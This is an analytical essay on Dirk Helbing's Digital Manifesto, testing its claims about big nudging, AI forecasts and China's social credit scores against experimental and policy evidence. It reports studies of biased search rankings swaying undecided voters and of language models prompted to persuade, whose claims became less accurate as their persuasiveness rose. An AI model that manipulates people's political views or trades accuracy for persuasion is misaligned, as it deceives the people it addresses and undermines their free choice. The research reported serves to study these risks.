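# Dirk Helbing on big nudging, citizen scores and AI as threats to democracy

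## Helbing, the Digital Manifesto and how it was received

Dirk Helbing, a professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich, has argued since the mid-2010s that governments and companies could use personal data and artificial intelligence to steer whole populations, and that democracies should not let them. The best-known statement of this view is the Digital Manifesto, which he and eight co-authors published in German in *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* in 2015 and in English in *Scientific American* on 25 February 2017. The Digital Manifesto warns mainly of "big nudging", which steers each person with suggestions tailored to their data, and the "citizen score", a single number that rates a person's conduct and determines their access to loans, jobs, travel and the like. It also argues that central control of a modern society would fail even if the people in charge meant well.

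### From traffic jams to FuturICT

Helbing came to politics from physics. According to the biographical note in his *Google as God?* (2013), he earned a doctorate in physics, ran the Institute of Transport & Economics at Dresden University of Technology, and became known for his models of pedestrian crowds and vehicle traffic.

Crowds and traffic are standard examples of complex systems, which have many interacting parts and whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from those parts. A "phantom" traffic jam, for example, forms without an accident or roadworks. One driver brakes a little, the next brakes a little harder, and some way back the cars stand still although nobody wanted to stop. Helbing concluded from such cases that a badly designed system will get out of control sooner or later, however skilled and well-meaning the people in it are. He thought the same was true of financial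 crises and wars.

Helbing coordinated FuturICT, an initiative to understand social, economic and technical systems together using big data. It competed for one of the European Commission's ten-year flagship grants and lost in January 2013 to projects on graphene and the human brain.

Big data are data sets too large, too fast-growing and too varied in form for people to check and organize by hand. In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, Helbing (2015) listed the four usual characteristics: volume, velocity, variety and veracity. Although veracity normally means truthfulness, he explained it here as meaning that the data are probably incomplete, unrepresentative and full of errors.

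*Google as God?*, from the year the FuturICT grant fell through, is the best source for judging how far the project resembled what Helbing later warned against, because it contains arguments on both sides. He rejected the idea that whoever knows everything can control everything. A computer cannot take the best decisions for all of us, he wrote, because the computing effort explodes with the size and complexity of the system. Supercomputers cannot even optimise a big city's traffic lights in real time. But he also wrote that managing a complex system requires a sound design, short-term forecasts that "need plenty of reliable real-time data", and feedback loops that support "the desired system behavior". He closed by calling for a Global Systems Science to help politicians and businesses make better decisions.

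So Helbing's plan relies on much the same tools as the system he feared: data about everyone, forecasts and feedback. The two differ in who holds the data and what gets steered. Helbing wanted data open to all, with compensation for the people who produce them, and he wanted to adjust the rules under which people interact, whereas the controllers he feared would adjust the people themselves. I think this difference matters, but it depends on whoever runs the system, and Helbing left open who decides which behaviour is desired.

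Two years later, writing about superintelligent machines, Helbing noted that "powerful tools will always attract people striving for power", which is also the best objection to his own plan. A system that forecasts social crises from everyone's data is such a tool. FuturICT would have built a good part of what the data dictatorship of the later warnings needs, although it was not such a dictatorship itself.

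### The April 2015 paper

By April 2015 Helbing was leading with this warning. He wrote that "the automation of society is next" and that people had to choose between a society run from the top, by coercion or manipulation, and one in which they decide freely and coordinate with each other.

The manipulation he had in mind included nudging, which means changing how choices are presented to steer behaviour without forbidding options or changing costs much. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts the fruit at eye level and the cake at the back, but not when it stops selling cake. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their book *Nudge*. The view behind it, called libertarian paternalism, is that institutions may steer people towards better choices as long as people stay free to choose otherwise. Helbing called nudging "soft paternalism"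 and grouped it with personalised advertising.

Helbing was alarmed because attempts to steer people's behaviour could now draw on detailed knowledge of them. He wrote that companies held some 3,000 to 5,000 personal records on more or less everyone in the industrialised world, and that predictions of individual behaviour seemed to come true more than 90% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with his complaint, elsewhere in the same paper, that people often take the results of big data on trust. His example was Google Flu Trends, Google's attempt to track influenza through search queries, which had turned out to predict poorly.

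The poor quality of the data raises the question of why anyone should fear the people who use them. Helbing gave a partial answer when he was asked whether anyone could run a society by surveillance, manipulation and coercion. He replied "probably yes", but not well and not for long. On this view, steering can influence and harm individuals but fails as a way to govern. The two claims need separate evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

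He also worried about punishment for minor offences. The paper reproduces a fine of 40 francs that the Zurich police sent him in 2007. The radar had measured 54 km/h, and the police deducted 3 km/h as a safety margin, which left the car 1 km/h over the limit. He says he was not the driver. With enough data, he argued, an authority could find and penalise every small mistake, and people who are not allowed to make mistakes stop trying new things. He nonetheless described himself as a strong supporter of digital tools and thought any attempt to stop the digital revolution would fail.

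### Nine authors and a crossroads

The Digital Manifesto followed later that year. It consists of a joint text and a set of sidebars, most of them signed. The English version, Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*, shows who is responsible for which parts.

| Author | Field and affiliation | Signed sidebar |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Helbing | Computational social science, ETH Zurich | Why big nudging is a poor way to solve problems |
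| Bruno S. Frey | Economics, University of Basel | Decentralisation, referenda and online deliberation |
| Gerd Gigerenzer | Risk and decision-making, Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Berlin | Digital risk literacy |
| Ernst Hafen | Molecular systems biology, ETH Zurich | A right to a copy of one's own data |
| Michael Hagner | Science studies, ETH Zurich | None |
| Yvonne Hofstetter | Law and AI, Teramark Technologies | Cybernetics and the control of society by machines |
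| Jeroen van den Hoven | Ethics and technology, Delft University of Technology | Building values into technology |
| Roberto V. Zicari | Databases, Goethe University Frankfurt | Five principles of big data ethics, with Zwitter |
| Andrej Zwitter | International relations and ethics, University of Groningen | Five principles of big data ethics, with Zicari |

The division matters because people tend to quote the whole manifesto as the verdict of nine experts. Only Helbing compares nudging with the way B. F. Skinner conditioned rats and pigeons. Gigerenzer also dislikes nudging, but for a different reason. He thinks people can learn to handle risks and digital media, much as most people in industrial countries learned to read. Hafen hardly discusses nudging. He wants European constitutions to guarantee everyone a digital copy of all data about them, which they could keep in cooperatives they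 own.

The joint text also has nine authors, but much of it closely follows Helbing's April paper. Both texts discuss the automation of society, a "wise king" who governs by data, the hacking of the Pentagon, and American parties that can no longer compromise, and both give the figure of 3 trillion dollars a year for cybercrime. Helbing probably supplied a large part of the draft.

The Digital Manifesto argued that automation had reached production and cars, and that society would be next. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of how feedback can control a system. Some researchers soon imagined running an economy that way but lacked the technology. The manifesto argued that the technology now existed and that Singapore and China were already using it.

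The Digital Manifesto describes two roads that society could take. On the first, a few decision-makers control ever more powerful algorithms, citizens lose their self-determination, and society falls back into "Feudalism 2.0". The second leads to "Democracy 2.0", in which citizens control their own data and take part in decisions. The manifesto proposes ten principles for getting there, starting with decentralisation. A figure shows the two roads as diverging curves of "societal success" over time, but the curves are not based on data. The figure also leaves out countries that go some way down both roads at once, such as one with strong data protection law and a handful of dominant platforms.

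### The forecasts, eleven years on

The authors supported their sense of urgency with forecasts about AI, and some of these have now come due.

The Digital Manifesto predicted that supercomputers would surpass human abilities "in almost all areas" between 2020 and 2060. Helbing had predicted earlier, in 2013, that supercomputers would exceed the performance of human brains within ten years, and in April 2015 he reported an expectation that they would have abilities comparable to the brain's in 5 to 25 years. The thresholds differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but the range widened each time.

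By December 2026 machines had not surpassed people in "almost all areas", though they had advanced very far in some. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked mathematics, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic had found with the company's AI, Claude. Ordinary paid work is a harder test of "almost all areas". The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The forecast's forty-year window makes it hard to get wrong, but it looks sound, and the earlier half of the window now looks more likely.

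The manifesto's forecast about jobs is much stronger in German than in English. In the English version, algorithms will have "threatened" around half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years. In *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, a reprint of the German text, Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) wrote that algorithms would probably displace (*verdrängen*) half of them. That period runs from about 2025 to 2035, and US figures so far show no losses on that scale. HRD America put US unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI since May 2023. Layoff counts leave out jobs that employers never fill. Axios reported in November on a study that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied, with AI as one possible cause, but even that is far from half of all jobs.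 The English wording has held up better, partly because almost any job can count as threatened.

The third forecast was that 40% of the top 500 companies would vanish within a decade. Nobody can check this as stated, because the authors did not say which list they meant or whether a company that merged or fell to rank 501 would count as vanished. Such rankings lose many names in any ten years, so even a large number of disappearances would not show that AI was the cause.

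The Digital Manifesto also predicted that in ten years' time the amount of data would double every twelve hours. At that rate, it would double sixty times in a month, growing by a factor of 2^60, or about a billion billion. No storage industry could keep up with that growth for even a few weeks.

### Alarmist, or not biting enough?

In the German text, the authors raise the question of alarmism themselves, straight after the warnings about superintelligence from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak. They do not answer yes or no, but say that the way the economy and society are organised will change fundamentally in any case.

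The AI researcher Tarek Besold responded in *Wider Vernunft und besseres Wissen?* (2017; roughly, "Against reason and better knowledge?"). He called the manifesto alarmist where it should have been alarming, and said that this damaged its own cause. His chapter appeared in the same Springer volume as the reprinted manifesto.

Much in the Digital Manifesto supports him. It describes "liberal paternalism" as in principle a totalitarian regime "with a rosy cover", which would also cover the canteen that puts fruit at eye level. Its treatment of the 2009 swine flu vaccination is worse. It reports that "a certain percentage" of those vaccinated developed narcolepsy, and calls it fortunate that more people did not get the vaccine. It gives neither the percentage nor an estimate of how much illness the vaccine prevented, and without both numbers the example cannot show that the campaign was a mistake.

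However, the Digital Manifesto concedes that manipulative technologies are "only partly effective", and its demand that people should control their own data does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. This is also why Besold's charge that the manifesto harms its own cause has some force. Readers who find that the claim about data doubling every twelve hours is wrong may stop reading before they reach the argument about rights.

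Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht had nearly the opposite complaint. In FIfF-Kommunikation (2015), the journal of a German association of computing professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility, he welcomed the manifesto as valuable and important but found it too heterogeneous and too loosely argued to reach readers who did not already share its worries. He also wanted it to be sharper and more biting. Both critics, however, doubted that the text would persuade people who did not already agree with it.

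In 2018 Helbing included both the April 2015 paper and the English manifesto in *Towards Digital Enlightenment*, a collection of essays he edited for Springer on the dark and light sides of the digital revolution.

The manifesto is still cited in German policy debate. Neuberger, Bimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Mensch und Gesellschaft in der digitalen Transformation*, a discussion paper for the German engineering academy acatech, cite it first in a footnote listing appeals for digital rights, ahead of the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism and the Contract for the Web. The list runs mostly by date, so first place reflects the manifesto's age. In the sentence above the footnote, they argue that debate must not stop at appeals that merely demand stronger digital rights and values. They want to see how anyone would put such demands into practice.

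## How big nudging is meant to work, and what experiments show

The Digital Manifesto describes big nudging as a loop. Suppose a man searches for burglar alarms and reads three articles about break-ins. Companies record his clicks, and an algorithm infers that he fears crime. It may also infer which party he is likely to vote for and what he will do next, as Helbing wrote in April 2015. Someone who wants his vote then sends him a story about burglaries in his district, next to a candidate's promise of more police. Whether he reads it or scrolls past, his response goes into his profile, so the next message fits him a little better.

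According to the authors, manipulation stays unnoticed only if the suggestion is so close to what a person already thinks that he takes it for his own idea. They call this the "resonance effect". Repetition then strengthens his original leaning until he gets little back except his own views, a state known as a filter bubble. Groups in different bubbles drift apart, as the authors think Democrats and Republicans have done.

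However, a suggestion close to a person's existing opinion cannot move them far. Helbing and his co-authors accept this, writing in Scientific American that a large change of opinion happens slowly, with a time lag, and is then hard to undo. Yet they also warn that governments might nudge undecided voters during elections, and that "whoever controls this technology can win elections". A slow process is badly suited to a campaign of a few weeks, so the warning makes more sense if a separate mechanism works on people who have no firm view. Experimenters have tested this mechanism quite directly.

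### The search-ranking experiment

During India's 2014 parliamentary election, the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided, English-speaking voters who had not yet cast their ballots. They published the results in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper with its full counts in *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

Participants first said whether they would vote for Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. They then looked up the candidates on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which linked to copies of real web pages. The results put the pages most favourable to Gandhi at the top for one group, to Kejriwal for another, and to Modi for another. After searching for less than five minutes on average, participants said again how they would vote.

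Before the search, 728 of the 2,150 participants chose the candidate their list would favour. Afterwards, 805 did, a relative increase of 10.6%, or 3.6 percentage points of all participants. Epstein and Robertson reported the relative increase and called it "vote manipulation power".

Only ten people showed any awareness that the ranking was biased. The researchers asked participants only whether anything about the ranking had bothered them, and concede that they probably missed some who had noticed the bias. Even so, the result counts against the idea that the resonance effect is required, because everyone in a group saw the same list, not tailored to any personal profile, and hardly anyone complained.

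The summary of the 2015 paper gives a larger figure, stating that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". For India, the researchers reached this figure by excluding 56 people who had supported the favoured candidate before the search but not afterwards. That leaves 672 supporters before and 805 after, an increase of 19.8%. They argued that a search engine with good profiles of its users would not show such people the biased list. No experiment had shown that a search engine could identify them in advance, and excluding everyone who moved in the unwanted direction makes any intervention look more effective.

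In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objected to the measure of vote manipulation power because it adds up the gains of rival candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. With three candidates it can exceed 100%. It would be 110% if each list raised its own candidate from 200 to 420 votes in a group of 600. She preferred to state each candidate's gain as a share of that candidate's group, which gives between 2% and 4% in India.

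The effect itself looks real. The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?*, a sceptical review, accepts that all 60 comparisons in the five original experiments went in the predicted direction. Later studies by Epstein's group also found the effect. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, measured a relative increase of 39.0% using the 2015 British election. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, studied people who had no strong opinion on the topic and found increases of 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for the origins of homosexuality.

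Both ways of counting are possible for these four experiments:

| Experiment | People shown a biased list | On the favoured side before | After | Relative increase | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego laboratory, Australian election (first of three) | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| US online, Australian election | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, election under way | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
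| US online, views on AI | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |

The effect was smallest among people who knew the politicians best. The Americans in the large online study rated their familiarity with the two Australian politicians at 1.9 out of 10, while the Indians rated their familiarity with the three candidates between 7.7 and 8.5.

In the Digital Manifesto, Gigerenzer describes the Indian experiment and writes that such manipulation raises a candidate's votes from undecided voters by an estimated "20 percentage points". In the Indian data, the increase was 3.6 points. His number probably comes from the "20% or more" in the paper's summary, with a relative increase restated as percentage points. It happens to be close to the 18.6 points from the American study, but those participants were judging an old election in another country.

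The claim has since grown. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, describes the 2015 study as showing that biased results can easily shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". The 80% is the relative increase among moderate Republicans in the American online study. They were one of many subgroups the researchers examined, and anyone who checks enough small groups will find a strikingly large figure in one of them. Zweig mistakenly places the 80% in the Indian data.

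Research from outside Epstein's group suggests that search rankings change opinions by affecting which side people read. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, gave people with mild opinions ten search results on a debated topic, half for and half against, and varied only the order. Most people changed their attitude after reading, but the order did not affect how much. In the earlier experiments, one side had dominated the first page, so participants mostly read that side. Draws and colleagues suspect that this is why their opinions changed. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) is consistent with this, since the bias of a ranking helped to predict opinion change only where people clicked through to the articles. A manipulator would therefore have to keep the other side off the first page, which outsiders could check more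 easily than a subtle reordering.

### How many votes would it move?

Suppose ten people in an electorate of 100 are undecided, and a manipulator reaches five of them. Without interference, those five would split 50:50 and their votes would cancel out. A shift of 20 points, the size Gigerenzer gives, would make the split 70:30. The favoured candidate would then get 3.5 of the five votes and the rival 1.5, which changes the margin between them by 2 points of the whole electorate.

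A shift of 2 points makes the split 52:48, or 2.6 votes against 2.4, and changes the margin by 0.2 points. In the same two-candidate example, the Indian figure of 3.6 points changes the margin by 0.36 points. The Australian election in the experiments was won by 0.24 points, so effects this small can matter, but only in extremely close contests.

Epstein and Robertson used a similar formula, multiplying the share of voters online by the share of those who are undecided and by the vote manipulation power. Zweig rejects this because the measure adds up two effects. But when two candidates start level, the formula gives the right margin, because a voter who changes sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Epstein and Robertson's mistake is to call vote manipulation power the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. When the candidates start level, the true proportion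 is half as large.

In his 2023 testimony, Epstein said that Google alone could shift between 6.4 million and 25.5 million votes in the 2024 presidential election. About 155 million Americans voted, so even the 20-point version of the example would change the margin by only 3.1 million votes. A larger change would require many more undecided voters or an effect that builds up. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, another paper from Epstein's group, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. In a campaign, however, voters also hear from the other side. The 2015 researchers could not rule out that their effect fades quickly. None of these experiments shows that a search company has rigged its rankings.

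### Nudges in general

Search rankings are one kind of nudge. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, 2022) pooled the published experiments on nudges of all kinds. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), it covered 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 43% of a standard deviation. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect that large puts the average nudged person ahead of about two thirds of people who were not nudged.

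Mertens also found moderate publication bias, meaning that successful experiments are more likely to be published than failed ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) considered this the main finding. After correcting for the bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, they found no evidence that nudges work on average. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, replied that the average is meaningless because the studies differ so much, and Maier's group answered in *Rejoinder*, published on Bayesian Spectacles. Both sides have a point. A default that enrols employees in a pension plan has little in common with a smiley on an electricity bill, and defaults often work well. But the claim that some nudges work is much weaker than the one Mertens made.

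Governments' own trials avoid much of the problem, since a nudge unit can count its failures too. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) collected 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They concluded that publication bias, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap, and differences between the kinds of nudge tested explained most of the rest. These trials dealt with matters such as filling in forms and claiming benefits, so they provide little direct evidence about votes. But they make the 2-point version of the example look more realistic than the 20-point one.

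### Does the profile help?

Personal data makes nudging "big", and the evidence on how much it helps goes against the Digital Manifesto. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. In some conversations the model knew the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In others the researchers had also used such opinions, along with details such as age, ideology and party, to train the model or select its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

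The conversations themselves worked much better. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, and one told to pack in facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The experiments used about a dozen facts per person, far fewer than the 3,000 to 5,000 records Helbing wrote about, so they leave open whether a much richer profile would do better. But his argument depends on the gain from personal data being large, and so far it is about a twentieth of what an untailored conversation achieves. The danger also comes from more people than he expected. With extra training, a small open model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, and using it doesn't require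 a central store of everyone's data.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change what people do as well as what they think. They asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. In their second experiment, a conversation of a few minutes with an AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Facts changed opinions the most but increased signing the least. The increase in signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

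This suggests a different route to power from the one in the Digital Manifesto. A campaign could get its own lukewarm supporters to the polls instead of trying to persuade undecided voters. Epstein and Robertson cite an experiment in which Facebook showed voting messages to 61 million users and about 340,000 more people voted, or roughly one for every 180 users. A platform that showed such messages only to one party's supporters could still tip a close election, and it would need to know little about each person beyond the party they prefer. The main obstacle for chatbots is getting voters' attention. The researchers paid participants to talk to the model, and few voters would otherwise spend seven minutes with a chatbot designed to get their signature.

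### Feeds and filter bubbles

The last link in the loop is the claim that personalised feeds increase polarisation. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook users with chronological ones. After three months, the users had spent less time on the platform, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the posts that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

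The results from X are less reassuring. In a ten-day experiment during the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds. On a 100-point scale, people's feelings towards the other party became about 2 points colder when they saw more of these posts and about 2 points warmer when they saw fewer. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some issues but did not dislike the other party more. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift, apparently because users had begun to follow conservative activists and kept seeing their posts.

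That asymmetry fits the manifesto's remark that such changes are hard to undo, and is probably the best support these experiments give Helbing's account of feeds. The Facebook results are evidence against the filter bubble as a main cause of polarisation, at least over three months. They cannot rule out a process that takes ten years. They also cannot rule out one that works on a whole society at once, because each participant's friends kept their usual feeds.

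### Thaler and Sunstein's defence, and the route planner

Thaler and Sunstein respond to the charge of manipulation by arguing that no arrangement is neutral. Somebody has to decide where the cake goes in the canteen, and they think it is better to choose an arrangement that helps people by their own standards. They add that people must be able to opt out easily, and that officials should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public.

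This works well for the canteen but less well for big nudging, which, unlike setting out food, requires keeping a file on each person. The publicity test is also harder to apply when every person sees something different.

In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein imagines "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose a car or a pension by accounting for costs people tend to overlook, such as fuel. These systems could fit their advice to each person, which would address one of Helbing's complaints, that no measure is good for everybody. Sunstein accepts that the people who run choice engines may serve themselves and exploit the biases the engines should correct. He calls an influence manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, and in his book *Manipulation* (2025) he argues for a right not to be manipulated. EU law already bans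 some manipulative AI.

Critics and advocates of nudging disagree less than the Digital Manifesto's language suggests. Helbing reports that Thaler's prime example of a good nudge is a satellite route planner, and he agrees that it is a good one. The user switches it on, sets the destination, chooses among several routes and can ignore the advice. In Helbing's view, big nudging also chooses the destination for the user and hides this.

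The distinction is a good one, but harder to apply than it looks. The voters in the Indian experiment also used a tool for their own purpose and could click on any result they liked, but they could not see the aim behind the order of the list. A route planner could have the same fault if it sent drivers past shops that had paid for the traffic. So besides setting the goal, the user needs some way to check that the tool is pursuing it.

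Gigerenzer wants people to learn risk literacy, the ability to deal with risks and digital media in an informed way, instead of being nudged or having algorithms decide for them. He thinks children should start learning it early. One of his examples is a doctoral student who kept his inbox open all day while writing his dissertation and learned to check it only three times a day.

The search experiments offer a partial test. In the American online study, the 120 people who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not (45.0% against 36.3%). Noticing the bias did not protect them, although the group was small. Explicit warnings worked better. When Epstein and colleagues named the favoured candidate in a banner above the results, the relative increase in support for that candidate fell from 39.0% to 22.1%. When they also marked which candidate each result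 favoured, it fell to 13.8%. People can thus use good information about bias, as Gigerenzer would expect, but somebody has to supply it. Only a list that alternated between the two candidates removed the effect completely, and it required no skill from the voter.

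## Citizen scores: the warning, China's practice and European law

Unlike big nudging, which works best when nobody notices it, a citizen score requires people to know they are being scored, because the fear of losing points changes their behaviour. The Digital Manifesto took its example from China. According to a box in its Scientific American version, China rates all citizens on a single scale, and everything they do raises or lowers their score, including their internet clicks and political conduct. The behaviour of friends and acquaintances also counts, which the manifesto calls clan liability. The stakes are loans, jobs and travel visas.

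The main text more carefully attributes the score to "recent reports", but the box omits that attribution. In the German version of the box, Helbing and colleagues described surveillance by ranking as *geplant* (planned), whereas the English version presents it as something China is already doing.

### The case against any score

Helbing and his co-authors thought it would make no difference whether a state or powerful companies set the rules, because people no longer choose freely once a wrong choice loses them points and those points decide about loans and jobs. Ordinary laws also penalise choices, but a citizen score goes further. A speeding fine punishes one act that a published law forbids, and paying it usually ends the matter. A score can include things no law forbids, and someone who loses points in one part of life may be penalised in another, for example when applying for a mortgage.

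They also argued that a system that watches everyone treats everyone as a suspect, which would end the presumption of innocence, and that its errors would be almost impossible to fight. Helbing, Seele and Beschorner (2022), in *HUMANS DEGRADED TO DATA POINTS*, wrote that error rates can exceed 95%, so that many innocent people end up on lists of suspects. Even a fairly good tool can have this problem. Suppose 100 people in 100,000 are cheats, and the tool catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 2% of the honest people. Its list will then contain 90 cheats and 1,998 honest people, so almost 96% of those listed are innocent.

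Finally, somebody has to decide what earns points, and this replaces the many goals people pursue in a free society with a single imposed one.

Helbing's use of the Chinese example caused a dispute in February 2022. According to Nebelspalter's *Plädoyer gegen Sprechverbote*, an opinion column that takes Helbing's side, a slide in one of his ETH lectures listed chickens, pigs, Chinese people and criminals as possible targets of the same algorithm. Chinese students objected that it equated them with pigs. Helbing received death threats, ETH's rector apologised to the university's Asian community, and Helbing had to apologise as well. He and his two co-authors then explained that he had meant to defend human dignity against scoring, though the slide named Chinese people rather than the government programme his argument was about.

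### What China built

Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates Chinese regulations, explained in China Law and Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018) that there is no "score". MERICS, a German research institute on China, came to the same conclusion, and wrote in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* that an all-encompassing score was not even part of the original plan.

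"Social credit" is a loose name for several systems. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI research centre on a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, lists four types: blacklists for serious violations of the law, a government-run financial credit register, commercial scores from technology firms, and city schemes that award and deduct points. Only 19 of about 330 cities had points schemes.

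Most of the punishment comes through the blacklists. Most of the people and companies on them are "judgment defaulters", who could pay what a court ordered but have not. Several agencies then sanction them jointly. MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies in 28 model cities, equal to about 0.5% of the population. The consequences can be grossly disproportionate. A court in Wuhan stopped a debtor from leaving the country over 593.55 yuan, less than 100 dollars. Some state schools refused places to defaulters' children, which is close to the clan liability described in the manifesto, although no score was involved.

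Officials have also used the lists for politics. In Inner Mongolia, they threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools where teaching in Mandarin was compulsory. In the city of Anqing, they blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient.

According to the Spectator's podcast *Chinese Whispers*, on which Daum appeared, the state system records people's dealings with government and is not connected to the data, such as clicks, that shopping and social media companies hold. Sesame Credit, a commercial scheme from Alibaba's financial affiliate, did use such data. It scored users from 350 to 950 and counted their personal connections as one of five factors. Rachel Botsman reported in Wired in 2017 that a high score could also speed up an application for a European visa. The manifesto's claims about friends and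 visas are probably based on Sesame Credit. That scheme mostly offered rewards to customers who had signed up, and the state later kept the technology companies out of its own system.

### Points in Rongcheng and "Meritown"

Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, has the best-known local score. According to the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system*, every adult starts with 1,000 points, can gain or lose them in more than 200 ways, and receives a grade from AAA to D. According to econlife (2018), a traffic ticket deducts 5 points, a heroic act adds 30, and drunk driving results in an automatic C.

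In one village in Rongcheng, ten "information gatherers" recorded good deeds. One of them walked around with pen and paper and gave a man 2 points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop. Another villager got 30 points for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan, and two others got 10 each for having a son in the army in Tibet. In the city centre, few people the newspaper spoke to had heard of the score.

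Liu and Rona-Tas found a harsher system in a city they call "Meritown", which officials regard as a national model. Its 2019 rules also gave every adult 1,000 points and contained 124 rewards and 265 penalties. Residents graded AAA got money off their heating bills, while those graded D faced police monitoring. Residents lost 10 points for not wearing a mask during the pandemic and 50 for abusing a family member. They could make up those 50 points with 300 hours of volunteering. This illustrates Helbing's objection that a one-dimensional scale makes unlike things interchangeable.

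A quarter of the 71 offences severe enough to lower a person's grade at once were political, more than any other kind. Two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal in China. The scheme also treated people unequally, as rules aimed at rural residents made up 28% of the penalties but only 6% of the rewards, according to SCCEI.

MERICS had described city scores as voluntary and compared them with airline loyalty programmes, since central authorities had banned punishments for low scores. That description fits Xiamen, where about 5% of residents activated an account, and Wuhu, where 1.5% did, but not the rules in Meritown, where Liu and Rona-Tas did fieldwork until 2022. The claim that "there is no score" is therefore true of China as a whole but not of some of its cities.

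Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 and found that about 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. Criticising a government programme in a survey may feel risky, so true approval could be lower. In a later experiment, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) found that students supported the systems less when told that the state could use them for repression.

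### The rules in 2025 and 2026

China has since limited the scoring of individuals and extended the grading of companies. *关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), roughly "Opinions on improving the social credit system", sets out the current policy and was issued by the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council. Local governments may still evaluate individuals, but only to inform rewards for the trustworthy, and they must leave out private information and anything unrelated to credit. Penalties that take away people's rights must be based on national law or on national or local regulations. People on the lists of serious offenders can still lose access to civil service jobs and public funds. The document also calls for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and independent online publishers, which brings the system nearer to policing speech.

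China's nearest equivalent to a nationwide grade is for companies. The State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), issued on 29 March, requires authorities to grade companies from A to D at least once a year, publish the rules and hear appeals. Ministries have until the end of 2026 to clear up company ratings that local governments run without following the national rules. China still had no general law on social credit in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

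| The manifesto on China | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| One scale for every citizen | Wrong. China has no national score for individuals, though some cities score their residents. |
| Internet clicks count | Wrong for the state system. Suzhou planned to penalise video gamers but never did. |
| Political conduct counts | Right for Meritown's score and for some uses of blacklists. |
| Friends' behaviour counts | Right for Sesame Credit. Some schools also punished the children of debtors. |
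| Loans, jobs and travel are at stake | Largely right for people on blacklists, but a score does not decide it. |
| The state wants to steer behaviour with central data | Right as a description of the plan. Agencies still shared data poorly in 2021. |

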